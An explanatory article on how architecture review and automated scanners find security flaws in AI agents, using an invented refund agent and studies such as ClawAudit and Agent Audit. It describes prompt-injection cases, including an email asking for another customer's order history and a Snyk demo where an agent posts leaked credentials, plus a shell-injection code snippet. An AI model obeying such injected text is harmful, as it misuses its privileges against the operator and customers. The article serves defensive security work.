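# Architecture review and automated scanning: which security flaws each finds in AI agents

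## Agents, scanners and the difference between a coding bug and a design flaw

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email or runs a command. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and purchasing. These agents often hold passwords, read private records and spend money, so someone has to check before release whether an outsider could use an agent to harm the company or its customers.

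Automated scanning and architecture review are the two broad ways to check an agent for security flaws. Scanners examine an agent's code, its behaviour when it runs, or its third-party components. They are cheap and can run after every change. In an architecture review, people examine the system's parts, data flows and permissions, and ask what the design takes for granted. Scanners work best on implementation bugs, where the code fails to do what the design intended. A design flaw is a weakness that remains even when the code implements the design correctly. In agents, design flaws often concern trust, meaning whose text the model will act on and with whose permissions.

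### One request, from email to refund

This invented example is a refund-support agent for an online shop, with eight planted flaws. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, converts attachments to text, issues refunds and sends replies. It reaches the order database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. It also loads a third-party skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability.

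Suppose a customer emails to say that their headphones arrived broken, and attaches the receipt as a PDF. Ordinary code around the model first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives. It contains the instructions of the operator (here the shop), the skill, a description of each tool, and the customer's email. The model continues this text with a short structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. The model outputs only text, so the surrounding code reads the request, contacts the MCP server using the agent's own account, and adds the order record to the end of the context.

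The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a request for the attachment. The code runs the PDF through a converter and adds the extracted text to the context also. On the next turn, the model outputs a request for a $60 refund. An employee reads a summary on an approval screen and approves the refund, and the payment system moves the money. Finally, the model outputs a request to the send-mail tool, which sends the customer a reply.

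*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the same loop in general terms, with the agent planning, calling tools, and exchanging information with users and the outside world. Many agents also have a memory. If an attacker gets text into that memory, it can influence the agent's actions long after the conversation in which it arrived.

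### Why an email can act as an instruction

By the end of that run, the context holds text from the shop, the skill's author, the customer, the order database and whoever made the PDF. The model receives all of it as one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), explains that a language model does not handle instructions and data separately. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that came before. If the customer's email includes a sentence telling the assistant to send over somebody else's order history, the model may treat that sentence just as it treats the shop's own instructions. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

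Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries completely prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database engine never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to give the operator priority, or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its own privileges. One practical rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so.

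MITRE is more optimistic in *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection entry in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The entry gives the cleaning of user input a "high" effectiveness rating. That rating may reflect the entry's worked example, in which a small program asks a chatbot to compare two catalogue entries and blocks the attack by checking that each input consists of "CWE-" and some digits. A complaint about headphones has no such fixed form, so David C's view is the safer one to plan on for the refund agent.

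Injected text can reach the agent in two ways. In direct prompt injection, as Chhabra and colleagues define it, the agent's user is the attacker. In indirect injection, the attacker supplies a web page, document or other material that the agent reads while working for someone else. The refund agent is open to both, since the injected text can come from a customer's email or from a PDF prepared by a stranger.

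Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) describes an indirect attack on an AI agent. The company, which sells security tools, built a small agent that investigates failed software builds. One of its tools reads the build logs, and the other posts a comment on a public page. An attacker hides a request for any keys and passwords in the logs inside the description of a proposed code change. The agent reads the description, fetches the logs, and posts four credentials where anyone can see them. Both tools worked as their makers intended, and Snyk reports that static analysis finds no injection flaw in the code. Credentials should not be in a build log, but outsiders could not read this one until the agent connected it to a public page. The demonstration shows that such a leak is possible but does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

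The problem also occurs outside demonstrations. GCVE's notice *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (October 2026) describes a fault in GitLab, a software development platform. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions, and the resulting commands could appear to come from other users.

### What each method takes in and gives back

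In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) of the US standards agency NIST recommend eleven techniques as a minimum for software developers. They point out that all verification needs a reference to compare the software with, such as a specification, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. Much of the difference between scanners and reviews is in where that reference comes from.

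Static analysis, or SAST, examines source code without running it and produces a list of warnings, usually tied to particular lines. Simple tools search for functions that programmers should no longer use. More capable ones perform taint analysis, which traces data from a source that an attacker can influence to a sink where it can do harm. The tool reports the path unless it finds a guard on the way, meaning a check that should stop dangerous data or an unauthorised caller. In the refund agent, an attachment's file name is a source and the command that starts the converter is a sink. These tools compare code with known error patterns, which their makers can write once and apply to everybody's code.

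Dynamic testing, or DAST, runs a system on a set of test inputs and lists the inputs that led to a visible failure. Testers have seen the crashes they report, so false alarms are scarce, which Black and colleagues count as an advantage. Failures that look like normal work are harder to recognise. For example, an email carrying the wrong customer's address looks much like any other email. Agents can also behave differently each time they are given the same input. MITRE advises testers to repeat each case several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

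Dependency scanning lists the third-party components in a product, with their versions, and compares them with lists of components known to be vulnerable or malicious. *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a typical advisory, which is a published notice of one vulnerability, for version 5.3.7 of the programming language PHP. With one common setting, a function that should have scrambled passwords returned the wrong value, and an attacker might have been able to log in with any password. A scanner that finds PHP 5.3.7 in a product reports a match. Because it relies on published records, it doesn't report vulnerabilities that nobody has published yet.

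An architecture review uses design documents, diagrams, lists of permissions and answers from the people who built the system to produce a ranked list of risks with proposed remedies. *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, a book chapter on InformIT by the software security specialist Gary McGraw, describes a process in which reviewers read the specifications, try out the software, and argue about how it works until their disagreements come to light. They then estimate how likely and how costly each attack would be. Threat modelling is the part of the review that lists what could go wrong at each component and each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system with different levels of trust. Reviewers look for trust assumptions, the beliefs a design relies on about who controls an input or what a component will do. They compare the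 design with the owner's intention about who may do what. Often nobody has written that intention down, so the reviewers have to establish it first.

NIST's minimum covers all four methods but excludes configuration files and access permissions. It states that machine-learning code needs specialised testing but does not describe that testing. The minimum therefore omits much of what governs an agent, including which records its accounts may read.

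Any of these methods can be measured by its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, and its recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds. If an agent has eight real flaws and a scanner makes four reports, two of them correct, the scanner's precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/8, or 25%. A release team that sees only the four reports can work out the precision by checking them, but not the recall, which requires a complete list of the flaws. Researchers get such a list by planting the flaws or agreeing on them beforehand. They also have to decide what counts as finding a flaw. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) accepted a report only if it named the right flaw at the right place in the design.

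### Where the distinction comes from

McGraw introduced "bug" and "flaw" in this sense in an article about a workshop in 2003. In February 2006, participants on a secure programming mailing list criticized the terms, and McGraw answered with definitions from the glossary of a forthcoming book. It defined a bug as a fairly simple implementation error that is easy to discover and fix, and a flaw as a defect in the design or architecture. McGraw thought the field was neglecting architecture and that a separate word would draw attention to it. The glossary also attributed half of all software security problems to design, but that share depends heavily on where one draws the line between bugs and flaws, which the other participants disputed.

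Chris Wysopal found "bug" and "flaw" overloaded and preferred "implementation defect" and "design defect", by analogy with manufacturing. Crocker (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, rejected the analogy because software has no faulty materials or worn parts, so a coding error is itself a low-level design error. Gunnar Peterson (2006), also in *Bugs and flaws*, distinguished the two by their remedy. A programmer can fix a bug where it occurs, while a flaw may need a fix elsewhere in the system. Jeff Williams saw requirements, architecture, design and code as models along one continuum. McGraw replied that nobody can find design flaws by staring at code. That is too strong, since McGraw's own chapter lists studying the code among the steps of a review. McGraw's colleague John Steven argued more modestly that clever people will find the problems anyway, and that classifying them helps with fixing them.

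The distinction remained in use, and people began to catalogue common design flaws. In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, set up a Center for Secure Design, whose members included McGraw and people from Google, Twitter, HP and elsewhere. *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) sets out the center's advice. Several of its recommendations could have been written with agents in mind: designers should never assume trust, should check permissions even after a user has logged in, and should consider how each external component adds ways to attack the system. Another is to keep data strictly separate from control instructions and never process instructions from untrusted sources. An agent that reads strangers' emails cannot guarantee this, for the reason David C gives, so its designers have to limit what a misled model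 could do.

Three years later, Santos, Tarrit and Mirakhorli, in *A Catalog of Security Architecture Weaknesses*, sorted 727 entries of MITRE's list by whether they concerned a security mechanism such as login or encryption. The resulting Common Architectural Weakness Enumeration has 224 entries of three kinds. In 45, the designer leaves out a mechanism that the system needs, and in 36 the designer chooses an unsuitable one. The other 143 are "realization" weaknesses, where the code implements a sound design incorrectly. Only the first two groups, 81 entries, are design flaws by the definition used here, so "architectural weakness" is the wider term. These figures count types of weakness and don't measure how often each type occurs in practice. Four people sorted the entries independently and disagreed on 84 of the 727 before settling their differences in discussion. The distinction between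 bugs and flaws is therefore usable, but informed people will sometimes classify the same weakness differently.

### A borderline case: the missing permission check

MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorisation, gives an example in which a web page looks up an employee by name. The code uses a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, but it never checks whether the requester is allowed to see employee records. According to MITRE, missing authorisation can originate in design or in implementation, so it can be either a flaw or a bug.

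The same missing check can be a coding bug or a design flaw, depending on what the designers intended. If the specification limits employee records to the personnel department and the programmer forgot the check, the code departs from the design and the omission is a bug. If the designers never considered who might request the records, the code follows the design and the omission is a design flaw. If there is no specification and nobody remembers a decision, the omission can't be classified until somebody states the rule.

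The same uncertainty limits automated tools. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness here, because tools have trouble with custom permission schemes and may raise false alarms about functions that are meant to be open to everyone. Dynamic testing may find every entry point that requires no permission, but a person still has to judge which of them should require it. MITRE rates the effectiveness of architecture or design review as "high". These are general ratings, not measurements on agents, but they make sense because the code does not contain the rule for which functions should require permission.

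Santos, Tarrit and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with logins. In one of their examples, the designers put the login check in software on the user's own computer, where an attacker can remove it. This is a design flaw, and fixing it requires a new design. In the other example, the designers correctly put the check on the server, but the programmer records a successful login as a "1" in a cookie, a small file that the user's browser stores and the user can edit. An attacker can get into this system too, by writing the "1" by hand, but this is a coding bug that can be fixed by changing the code.

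### The eight flaws in the refund agent

The first flaw below is an implementation bug in the shop's own code, and the second is a bug in someone else's code. The other six are design flaws, because the shop intended the system to work the way it does.

1. **The attachment's name.** The code puts the file name of each attachment into a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes. A sender who chooses the name carefully can add a command of their own. The designers wanted a file conversion and nothing more, and a programmer can repair the fault on the spot.

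2. **The PDF library.** The converter relies on a third-party library with a published vulnerability. The shop's code may be faultless and the agent is still exposed whenever it opens a PDF.

3. **The skill's authority.** The agent loads the third-party skill's text with the same standing as the operator's instructions. Whoever controls the next version of the skill can therefore give the agent orders.

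4. **The open order server.** The MCP server for orders answers without a login, because the designers assumed that only the agent would ever contact it. In MITRE's catalogue this is missing authentication for a critical function, which MITRE's *CWE VIEW* for architects groups with other failures to establish who is calling.

5. **Staff by display name.** The agent recognises staff by the name shown beside an email address, and the sender chooses that name. Santos, Tarrit and colleagues describe a close relative, a system that trusts messages from certain internet addresses although attackers can forge them. In both, the designers did provide an identity check and picked one that proves nothing.

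6. **The lookup account.** The order-lookup tool uses an account that can read every customer's records, although each request concerns one customer. MITRE draws the distinction with medical files: a database may admit only one approved account, while each record should be open only to the patient and the patient's doctor.

7. **The combination.** Strangers' emails, customer records and the send-mail tool meet in one context, so an email can ask for the records and the tool can deliver them. Each of the three is necessary for the job. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Snyk recommends, holds that an agent should never have untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to change or send things all at once.

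8. **The approval screen.** The employee who approves a refund sees a summary that the agent wrote. If an email has misled the model, the summary can be misleading too, and the employee has nothing on the screen to compare it with. MITRE's view for architects includes the general form of this weakness, a product that fails to display what a person would need to judge whether an action is safe.

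## Static analysis of an agent's source code

Flaw 1 in the refund agent, the attachment's name, is a textbook target for static analysis. In simplified form, the faulty code looks like this:

```
name = attachment.filename
command = "convert-to-text " + name
run_in_shell(command)
```

The attack works because a shell treats certain characters as separators between commands. The usual fix is to run the converter directly and pass the name as a separate argument, so no shell interprets the name.

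### From the file name to the shell

The simplest static analysers use pattern rules, which describe the shape of risky code, and report every place where that shape occurs. For flaw 1, a rule could match any call to `run_in_shell` whose argument is not a fixed string. It would match the third line above, but also a harmless call in which the variable part is today's date, because the rule does not check where a value came from.

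Taint analysis does take it into account. The documentation of Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, describes the steps of a taint rule, which apply to flaw 1 as follows.

1. **Source.** The rule lists attachment names as untrusted, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. **Path.** By default, taint spreads through assignments, operators and function calls. Joining `name` to other text makes `command` tainted too.
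3. **Guard.** The rule can list functions that make a value safe, such as one that quotes a file name for the shell. Semgrep calls these sanitizers. There is none here, so the mark stays.
4. **Sink.** The rule lists `run_in_shell` as a place where tainted data does harm, and `command` arrives there.
5. **Report.** The analyser prints a warning at the third line, with a trace of the route from source to sink.

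Semgrep shows only one trace for each sink. If the email's subject line also went into the command, a programmer who fixed the first path would not see the second until the next scan.

People have to write these lists, and a mistake in one can hide the flaw. The analyser reports nothing if attachment names are missing from the list of sources. It also reports nothing if the shop lists its own cleaning function as a guard but that function removes only spaces, because the analyser doesn't check that listed guards work. InfoQ (2026) reports that users of CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can now declare their own guards without writing query code. This makes it easier to remove false alarms, but users can also hide real flaws more easily by accident.

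In a real agent, the three lines would probably sit in different functions and files, which also makes the flaw harder to find. Semgrep's basic taint analysis stays within one function. Following data across functions and files requires the paid version, for which the company recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core. According to GitHub's documentation, CodeQL similarly has a local data flow analysis, which is fast, and a global one, which covers the whole program and takes much more computing.

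### Where the model interrupts the path

In flaw 1, the file name goes from the email to the shell without passing through the model. If the model instead chooses which attachment to convert and writes the file name into its tool request, the name enters the prompt as text and comes back in the model's output. No line of source code copies the name from the prompt to the output, so a taint analyser has no path to follow.

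*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's answer as a source, so they lose track of any data flow that passes through the model. Its example comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer and can execute commands there. An attacker sends a message containing a command to read the computer's password file. OpenClaw runs the command if the model requests it, but the source code doesn't show whether the model will.

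One crude solution is to treat every model output as tainted. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each pairing a value that a program inserts into a prompt with a dangerous operation later in the same program. In 110 pairs, reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could reach the operation. Treating every output as tainted catches all 110 but also raises false alarms on the other 243, for a precision of 31.2%.

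The paper's own tool, PRISM, first estimates how much of each inserted value survives in the output. The value may come back word for word, as a paraphrase, as a summary, as a single score or decision, or not at all. PRISM drops the values that leave no trace and uses a language model to follow the rest through the code. In its best configuration, it found 93.6% of the 110 pairs with a precision of 72.5%. Those percentages imply 7 misses and 39 false alarms, but the paper's error analysis counts 17 of each, so the figures are best read as approximate. The inserted value reached a dangerous operation in 7 of 8 pairs when the model was writing shell commands, but in none of 11 when it was writing a general summary.

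An attacker can also influence an agent's tool call without any of the attacker's text appearing in it. For example, a customer's email may lead the model to request a refund, but the payment tool receives only an order number and an amount. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that this is partly why traditional taint analysis does not transfer directly to agents. Its tool, NeuroTaint, searches the log of a completed run for such influence, so it is not a form of static analysis.

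An analyser for agents therefore needs longer lists of sources and sinks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sources that include users' goals, retrieved documents, tool results, the arguments in a model's tool requests, earlier memory entries and skill descriptions. Its sinks include the shell, prompt templates, the code that writes to memory, skill loaders, log files and functions that fetch web addresses. Memory is on both lists because text that an attacker gets into it can later become a source.

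Commercial tools have begun to add parts of this. Snyk's analyser now treats model output as a source, according to an undated notice by Cupovic in *Snyk Code Improvements*, so the description by Xu and colleagues does not fit every product. GitHub instead began by treating the prompt as a sink. In February 2026, it added an experimental Python query for prompt injection, as reported in *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). In July, its announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) described a new JavaScript and TypeScript query for untrusted values that reach the system prompt, the part of the context reserved for the operator's instructions.

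The system prompt is a sensible sink because text from strangers should not reach it. Writing a rule for the rest of the context is harder. The refund agent has to read customers' emails, so a rule that flagged every email reaching the model would flag the agent's normal work.

Agent frameworks, the libraries that many developers build on, also complicate static analysis. A programmer may register a tool in one file, and the framework later calls it from its own code, so the program contains no visible call to the tool. *AgentFlow* (2026) recovers these hidden links. It analysed 59 of 60 test projects and found a median of 28 links per project, while two earlier tools found medians of 2 and 0. A higher count does not prove that the links are correct, but an analyser that finds no links between an agent's parts cannot trace data from one to another.

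### ClawAudit's test on published OpenClaw flaws

Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured in the most detail how ordinary scanners perform on an agent. In their June 2026 study, they introduced ClawAudit, a set of static rules for agents, and tested it on flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers had already published and fixed.

They collected 602 advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026, looked for the code change that repaired each flaw, and used the version just before the repair as the vulnerable code. They dropped 130 advisories for which they could not recover the repair and 26 with no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan, leaving 446. These counts don't entirely agree with an appendix, which lists only 365 of the 602 as having a usable reference to a repair.

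The researchers used the 229 advisories published before 1 April to write the rules. They collected the other 217 after finishing the rules, and tested the rules on them once. This separation matters because anyone can write rules that match flaws they have already studied.

Semgrep Pro ran with about 2,815 general rules, and CodeQL ran with its 104 extended security queries for JavaScript. Each tool then ran again with the ClawAudit rules added, 47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL.

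| Tools | Held-out advisories found, of 217 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 47 | 21.7% |
| CodeQL | 30 | 13.8% |
| Semgrep Pro and CodeQL together | 68 | 31.3% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit rules | 145 | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit rules | 163 | 75.1% |

The two general tools overlapped on only 9 advisories, so a team gains something by running both. Together they still missed more than two thirds of the published flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to rules written for conventional web applications, which rarely load skills, write to a model's memory or fetch addresses that a model supplied. The test used CodeQL 2.23.5, which predates GitHub's prompt-injection queries, so the current version might find somewhat more.

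The new rules mostly look for a risky operation with no guard near it. One matches code that puts a working folder's uncleaned name into the system prompt. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so whoever names the folder can insert text that looks like a separate instruction. A version of flaw 1 could arise the same way if the refund agent's code copied attachment names into the shop's instructions.

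#### Why the recall figures are generous

ClawAudit's scoring counts an advisory as found if the tool reports anything in any file that the repair changed. If the repair of flaw 1 changes `converter.py`, and a scanner warns about a badly chosen random number elsewhere in that file, the scanner is credited with finding flaw 1, even though a programmer would learn nothing about the shell command from the warning. Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues, by contrast, required a finding to identify the right flaw at the right place.

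Zhang, Li and colleagues chose the looser test because repairs often move code around, which makes exact line matching unreliable. They acknowledge it can overcount detections. It can also undercount them when a tool correctly reports a problem's origin in a file the repair didn't change.

The test also made the flaws easier to find, because each snapshot contained only the files that the repair changed, usually less than 30 kB in total, rather than the whole program. The benchmark did not include comparable files without flaws.

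This lenient scoring probably helps the new rules more than the old ones, because the new rules produce far more findings. On the full OpenClaw code, CodeQL's standard queries produced 216 findings, and CodeQL with ClawAudit produced 3,756, about 17 times as many. With more findings, there are more chances for one to land in a repaired file for an unrelated reason, and the paper does not measure how often that happened. Recall on the held-out advisories stayed within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the rules were not tailored to particular old flaws, although a rule that matched a great deal of code everywhere would also pass that check.

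Recall here is also measured only against flaws that people had already found, published and repaired in the code. A design flaw that nobody recognised as a security problem never became an advisory, so recall over all of OpenClaw's flaws is unknown.

### What the findings cost to check

Zhang, Li and colleagues estimated the effort of using these rules by scanning all 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in the OpenClaw repository as of 5 June 2026. Semgrep with ClawAudit reported 3,473 findings outside test code, and CodeQL with ClawAudit reported 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool and judged 3 from each to be real, a precision of 12%. A finding counted as real if the code matched the weakness the rule describes, even if the reviewer had not shown that an attacker could exploit it.

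If a person needs ten minutes to check each finding (an assumption, not a figure from the study), the Semgrep list takes about 579 hours and the CodeQL list takes 626 hours. Either is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. At 12% precision, it takes about 83 minutes of checking to identify each real finding.

The 12% estimate is very uncertain. With 3 real findings in a simple random sample of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 31%. Semgrep's 3,473 findings might therefore include fewer than 90 real ones or more than 1,000, and each real one might take anywhere from half an hour to more than six hours to find.

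The precision of the whole list may be well below 12%, because the researchers stratified the sample by rule to cover a range of rules. For example, if one rule produces 1,000 findings and another produces 5, a reviewer might check one from each and find that only the second is real. Half of that sample is real, but perhaps only 5 of the 1,005 findings are. In the researchers' sample, the six real findings came from six different narrow rules, and none came from the rules with the most findings. A team with limited time would do better to check the narrow rules first, as Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend.

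One published rule shows how false alarms arise. It reports code that builds a file path from a variable whose name contains a word such as "user", "input" or "filename", unless the same function also calls one of about eight named checks. It therefore flags such a variable even if the administrator set the path or the program checked it earlier in another function. The rule can also miss real flaws because it accepts `startsWith`, a common text comparison, as a check. A call to `startsWith` anywhere in the function suppresses the report, even if the call concerns a different variable.

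Real taint analysis would avoid some of these errors, but on code of this size it ran out of time. The researchers gave each of CodeQL's 104 standard queries four hours on the full repository, using a machine with 64 logical cores. 21 queries did not finish, including the command-injection query, which looks for errors like flaw 1. ClawAudit's queries finished in seconds or minutes, since most of them examine one function at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that the standard queries fail in general, and these queries would probably finish on an agent as small as the refund agent. A release team should still check that every query finished, because a query that times out adds no warnings to the list, just like one that finds nothing.

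Checking the results of a narrower tool can take much less time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a static analyser that looks only for loops in which an agent can keep calling a model or tool without limit. It flagged 340 candidates across 6,549 agent repositories, and 68 of them were real. A language model then discarded 266 false positives, leaving 74 candidates that included all 68 real ones. At ten minutes per candidate, this reduces the checking time from about 57 hours to 12.

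Modelling the agent frameworks was also important. When Hou and colleagues switched that part off, only 61 of the 276 problems the tool reported after filtering were real. The result may not carry over to other flaws, because a missing limit on repetition is unusually easy to define.

### Which flaws the rules caught

ClawAudit's gains varied by type of flaw. The table gives recall before and after the researchers added their rules. It covers all 446 advisories, including the 229 they used to write the rules, so the later figures may be too high. Most of the groups are also small.

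| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after | CodeQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a symbolic link to a forbidden file | 15 | 0% → 87% | 20% → 87% |
| Path traversal | 31 | 16% → 84% | 16% → 81% |
| File or permission changes between check and use | 10 | 10% → 90% | 30% → 90% |
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | 23% → 58% | 9% → 81% |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-285) | 18 | 17% → 67% | 0% → 83% |
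| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | 10 | 10% → 50% | 0% → 40% |
| Access through a resource number the user supplies | 10 | 40% → 50% | 0% → 60% |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 13% → 38% | 13% → 50% |
| Information exposure | 10 | 0% → 40% | 10% → 80% |

Both tools exceeded 80% recall on only the first three types in the table. An attacker can use a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, to lead a program out of its permitted folder. Path traversal does the same with a file path that leads out of the folder. In both cases, the vulnerable code opens a file without a particular check, a pattern that a rule can describe.

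Many missing permission checks also have a recognisable form. CodeQL did better than Semgrep on authorisation bypass because its rules can recognise a call to a named checking function anywhere in the surrounding function, while the Semgrep rules depend more on the code right next to the operation. The gain was uneven across the two MITRE catalogue entries that the paper labels "missing authorisation". The rules did well on CWE-285 but found at most half of the ten advisories under CWE-862, which MITRE also considers hard for automated tools.

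Zhang, Li and colleagues name three types of flaw that resisted the rules. The clearest is the incomplete denylist. Suppose the refund agent refuses dangerous types of attachment, but its list omits one. The code that checks the list is correct, so only someone who knows which types are dangerous can notice the omission. Information exposure is difficult to detect because secrets can leak through logs, error messages, web addresses and other routes, each of which looks different in code. A tool also has to be told which strings are secret. CodeQL with ClawAudit still found 8 of the 10 information-exposure advisories, so "resisted" is too strong a word for that combination.

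The third type concerns who owns a resource, for example whether an order belongs to the customer who asks for it. If the program has a named function for checking ownership, a rule can report places that fail to call it. Otherwise the vulnerable code looks the same as correct code, as in MITRE's example of the employee records. To find most of the remaining flaws, a tool would need a statement of what the designers intended.

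Static analysis can find more flaws when somebody supplies the knowledge it lacks. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) describes an experimental query for one particular kind of incomplete denylist. Some programs refuse to contact private network addresses but recognise them only in the older IPv4 format, so an attacker can get past the check by writing the same address in a newer notation. Once security engineers understood that omission, they could write a rule for everyone to use. If only one organisation uses a list, that organisation has to write the rule itself.

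Static analysis is well suited to finding command injection, the type to which flaw 1 belongs, but the scanners still missed many cases. Of the 10 held-out command-injection advisories, Semgrep Pro found 3 and CodeQL found 1. With ClawAudit, each found 6 (60%), down from 80% for Semgrep Pro and 90% for CodeQL on the earlier advisories. Two of the CodeQL rules described the faulty code too narrowly and missed variants that appeared later. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no command-injection flaws.

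### Agent Audit and the weight given to a guard

While ClawAudit covers code, *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that also reads an agent's configuration files, mainly for agents written in Python. It checks for passwords left in files, tools with access to too much of the disk, and MCP servers that require no login. It might therefore report flaw 4, the open order server, if the shop's configuration recorded how the agent connects to it. General code analysers such as Semgrep and the Python scanner Bandit scored zero on this kind of problem in the paper's test.

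Agent Audit checks code by running taint analysis within one function at a time, treating the function's parameters, web requests and model output as sources of untrusted data. Treating every parameter as untrusted partly makes up for not following data between functions, because the tool can report a dangerous converter function without finding its callers. However, it may also report functions that only ever receive safe values.

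Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a function that the model can call as a tool and at 0.55 elsewhere. If there is a guard, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20. It shows findings of at least 0.60 as warnings and hides those below 0.30. Leaving aside other adjustments, flaw 1 would score 0.90 inside a tool and appear as a warning, but with a guard it would score 0.18 and be hidden.

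That is right if the guard quotes the file name for the shell. But Agent Audit's list of guards also includes `isinstance`, a Python function that checks a value's type. A malicious file name is text like any other, so it passes that check. Under the published scoring, adding the check would hide flaw 1 without fixing it.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on their own benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep found 10 of the 42. They report that Bandit found 11 flaws and missed 26, but don't explain what happened to the other five. They calculate Bandit's recall as 29.7% from those 37 flaws, but it would be 26% if all 42 were counted.

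The benchmark matched findings by file and line, a stricter test than ClawAudit's. But the same people chose the flaws and wrote the rules, and they report no held-out set. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations and 12 were exposed passwords or keys, so more than half were of kinds that Agent Audit was built to cover. The results show that a tool can find such problems when it has rules for them, but they are weak evidence of recall on an unfamiliar agent. The 87% precision comes from small samples chosen because they contained flaws. ClawAudit's 12% is uncertain, but it is closer to what a team might see in a large working program.

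### How few sensitive operations are vulnerabilities

A scanner can also reduce false alarms by collecting more evidence about each operation before calling it a flaw. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that contain the same command. The first passes the model's input to the command. The second replaces the input with fixed text before the command runs. The third passes the input to the command only after checking it against a list of permitted values. A pattern rule that looks only for the command reports all three, although the first is by far the most likely to be dangerous.

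Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, traces backwards from each sensitive operation, such as running a command, writing a file or contacting another computer. It records whether untrusted data might reach the operation and whether anything on the way looks like a guard. In 67 agent repositories, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that data from an agent's input or another outside source might reach 41% of them, and it found a possible guard for 13% of them.

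AgentSecGraph traced data much better for familiar operations than for those typical of agents. It found a possible source for 84% of file writes but for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. These percentages don't measure how many vulnerabilities there are. A missing connection may mean that the operation is safe, or that the tool failed to trace the data. AgentSecGraph also does not test whether a guard works.

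Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions, sometimes by running the code with its external effects disabled. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions, because of a guard or a limit on how people use the program. Cui did not choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate what share of sensitive operations are vulnerable. They do show why an analyst cannot treat every path from an input to a powerful function as a flaw.

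AgentSecGraph has a field for the privileges an operation runs with, but it found no explicit evidence of them for any of the 23,866 operations. That information is needed to detect flaw 6, the order-lookup account that can read every customer's records, because the code that looks up one order can be identical whether its account may read one customer's records or everyone's.

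## Scanning dependencies, tool servers and skills

Dependency scanning can find flaw 2, the PDF library with a published vulnerability.

The scanner first lists the agent's components. It takes them from the files in which programmers declare the libraries they use or, preferably, from the lock file, which records the exact version of every package the installer fetched. The lock file also includes the libraries that those declared libraries depend on. For example, the refund agent's programmers may have asked only for a document converter, which then brought in the PDF library. Many organisations keep the list as a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory in a standard format. Code that a programmer copied into the project by hand usually appears in none of these files, so the scanner can miss it.

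Next, the scanner compares each name and version with a database of advisories. Suppose the shop has version 4.2.1 of the PDF library, and an advisory covers every version before 4.2.3. The scanner reports a match, and the shop can fix flaw 2 by installing 4.2.3. Scanners can also raise false alarms. For example, Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version of a library without changing its main version number, so a scanner that compares only those numbers still reports the flaw.

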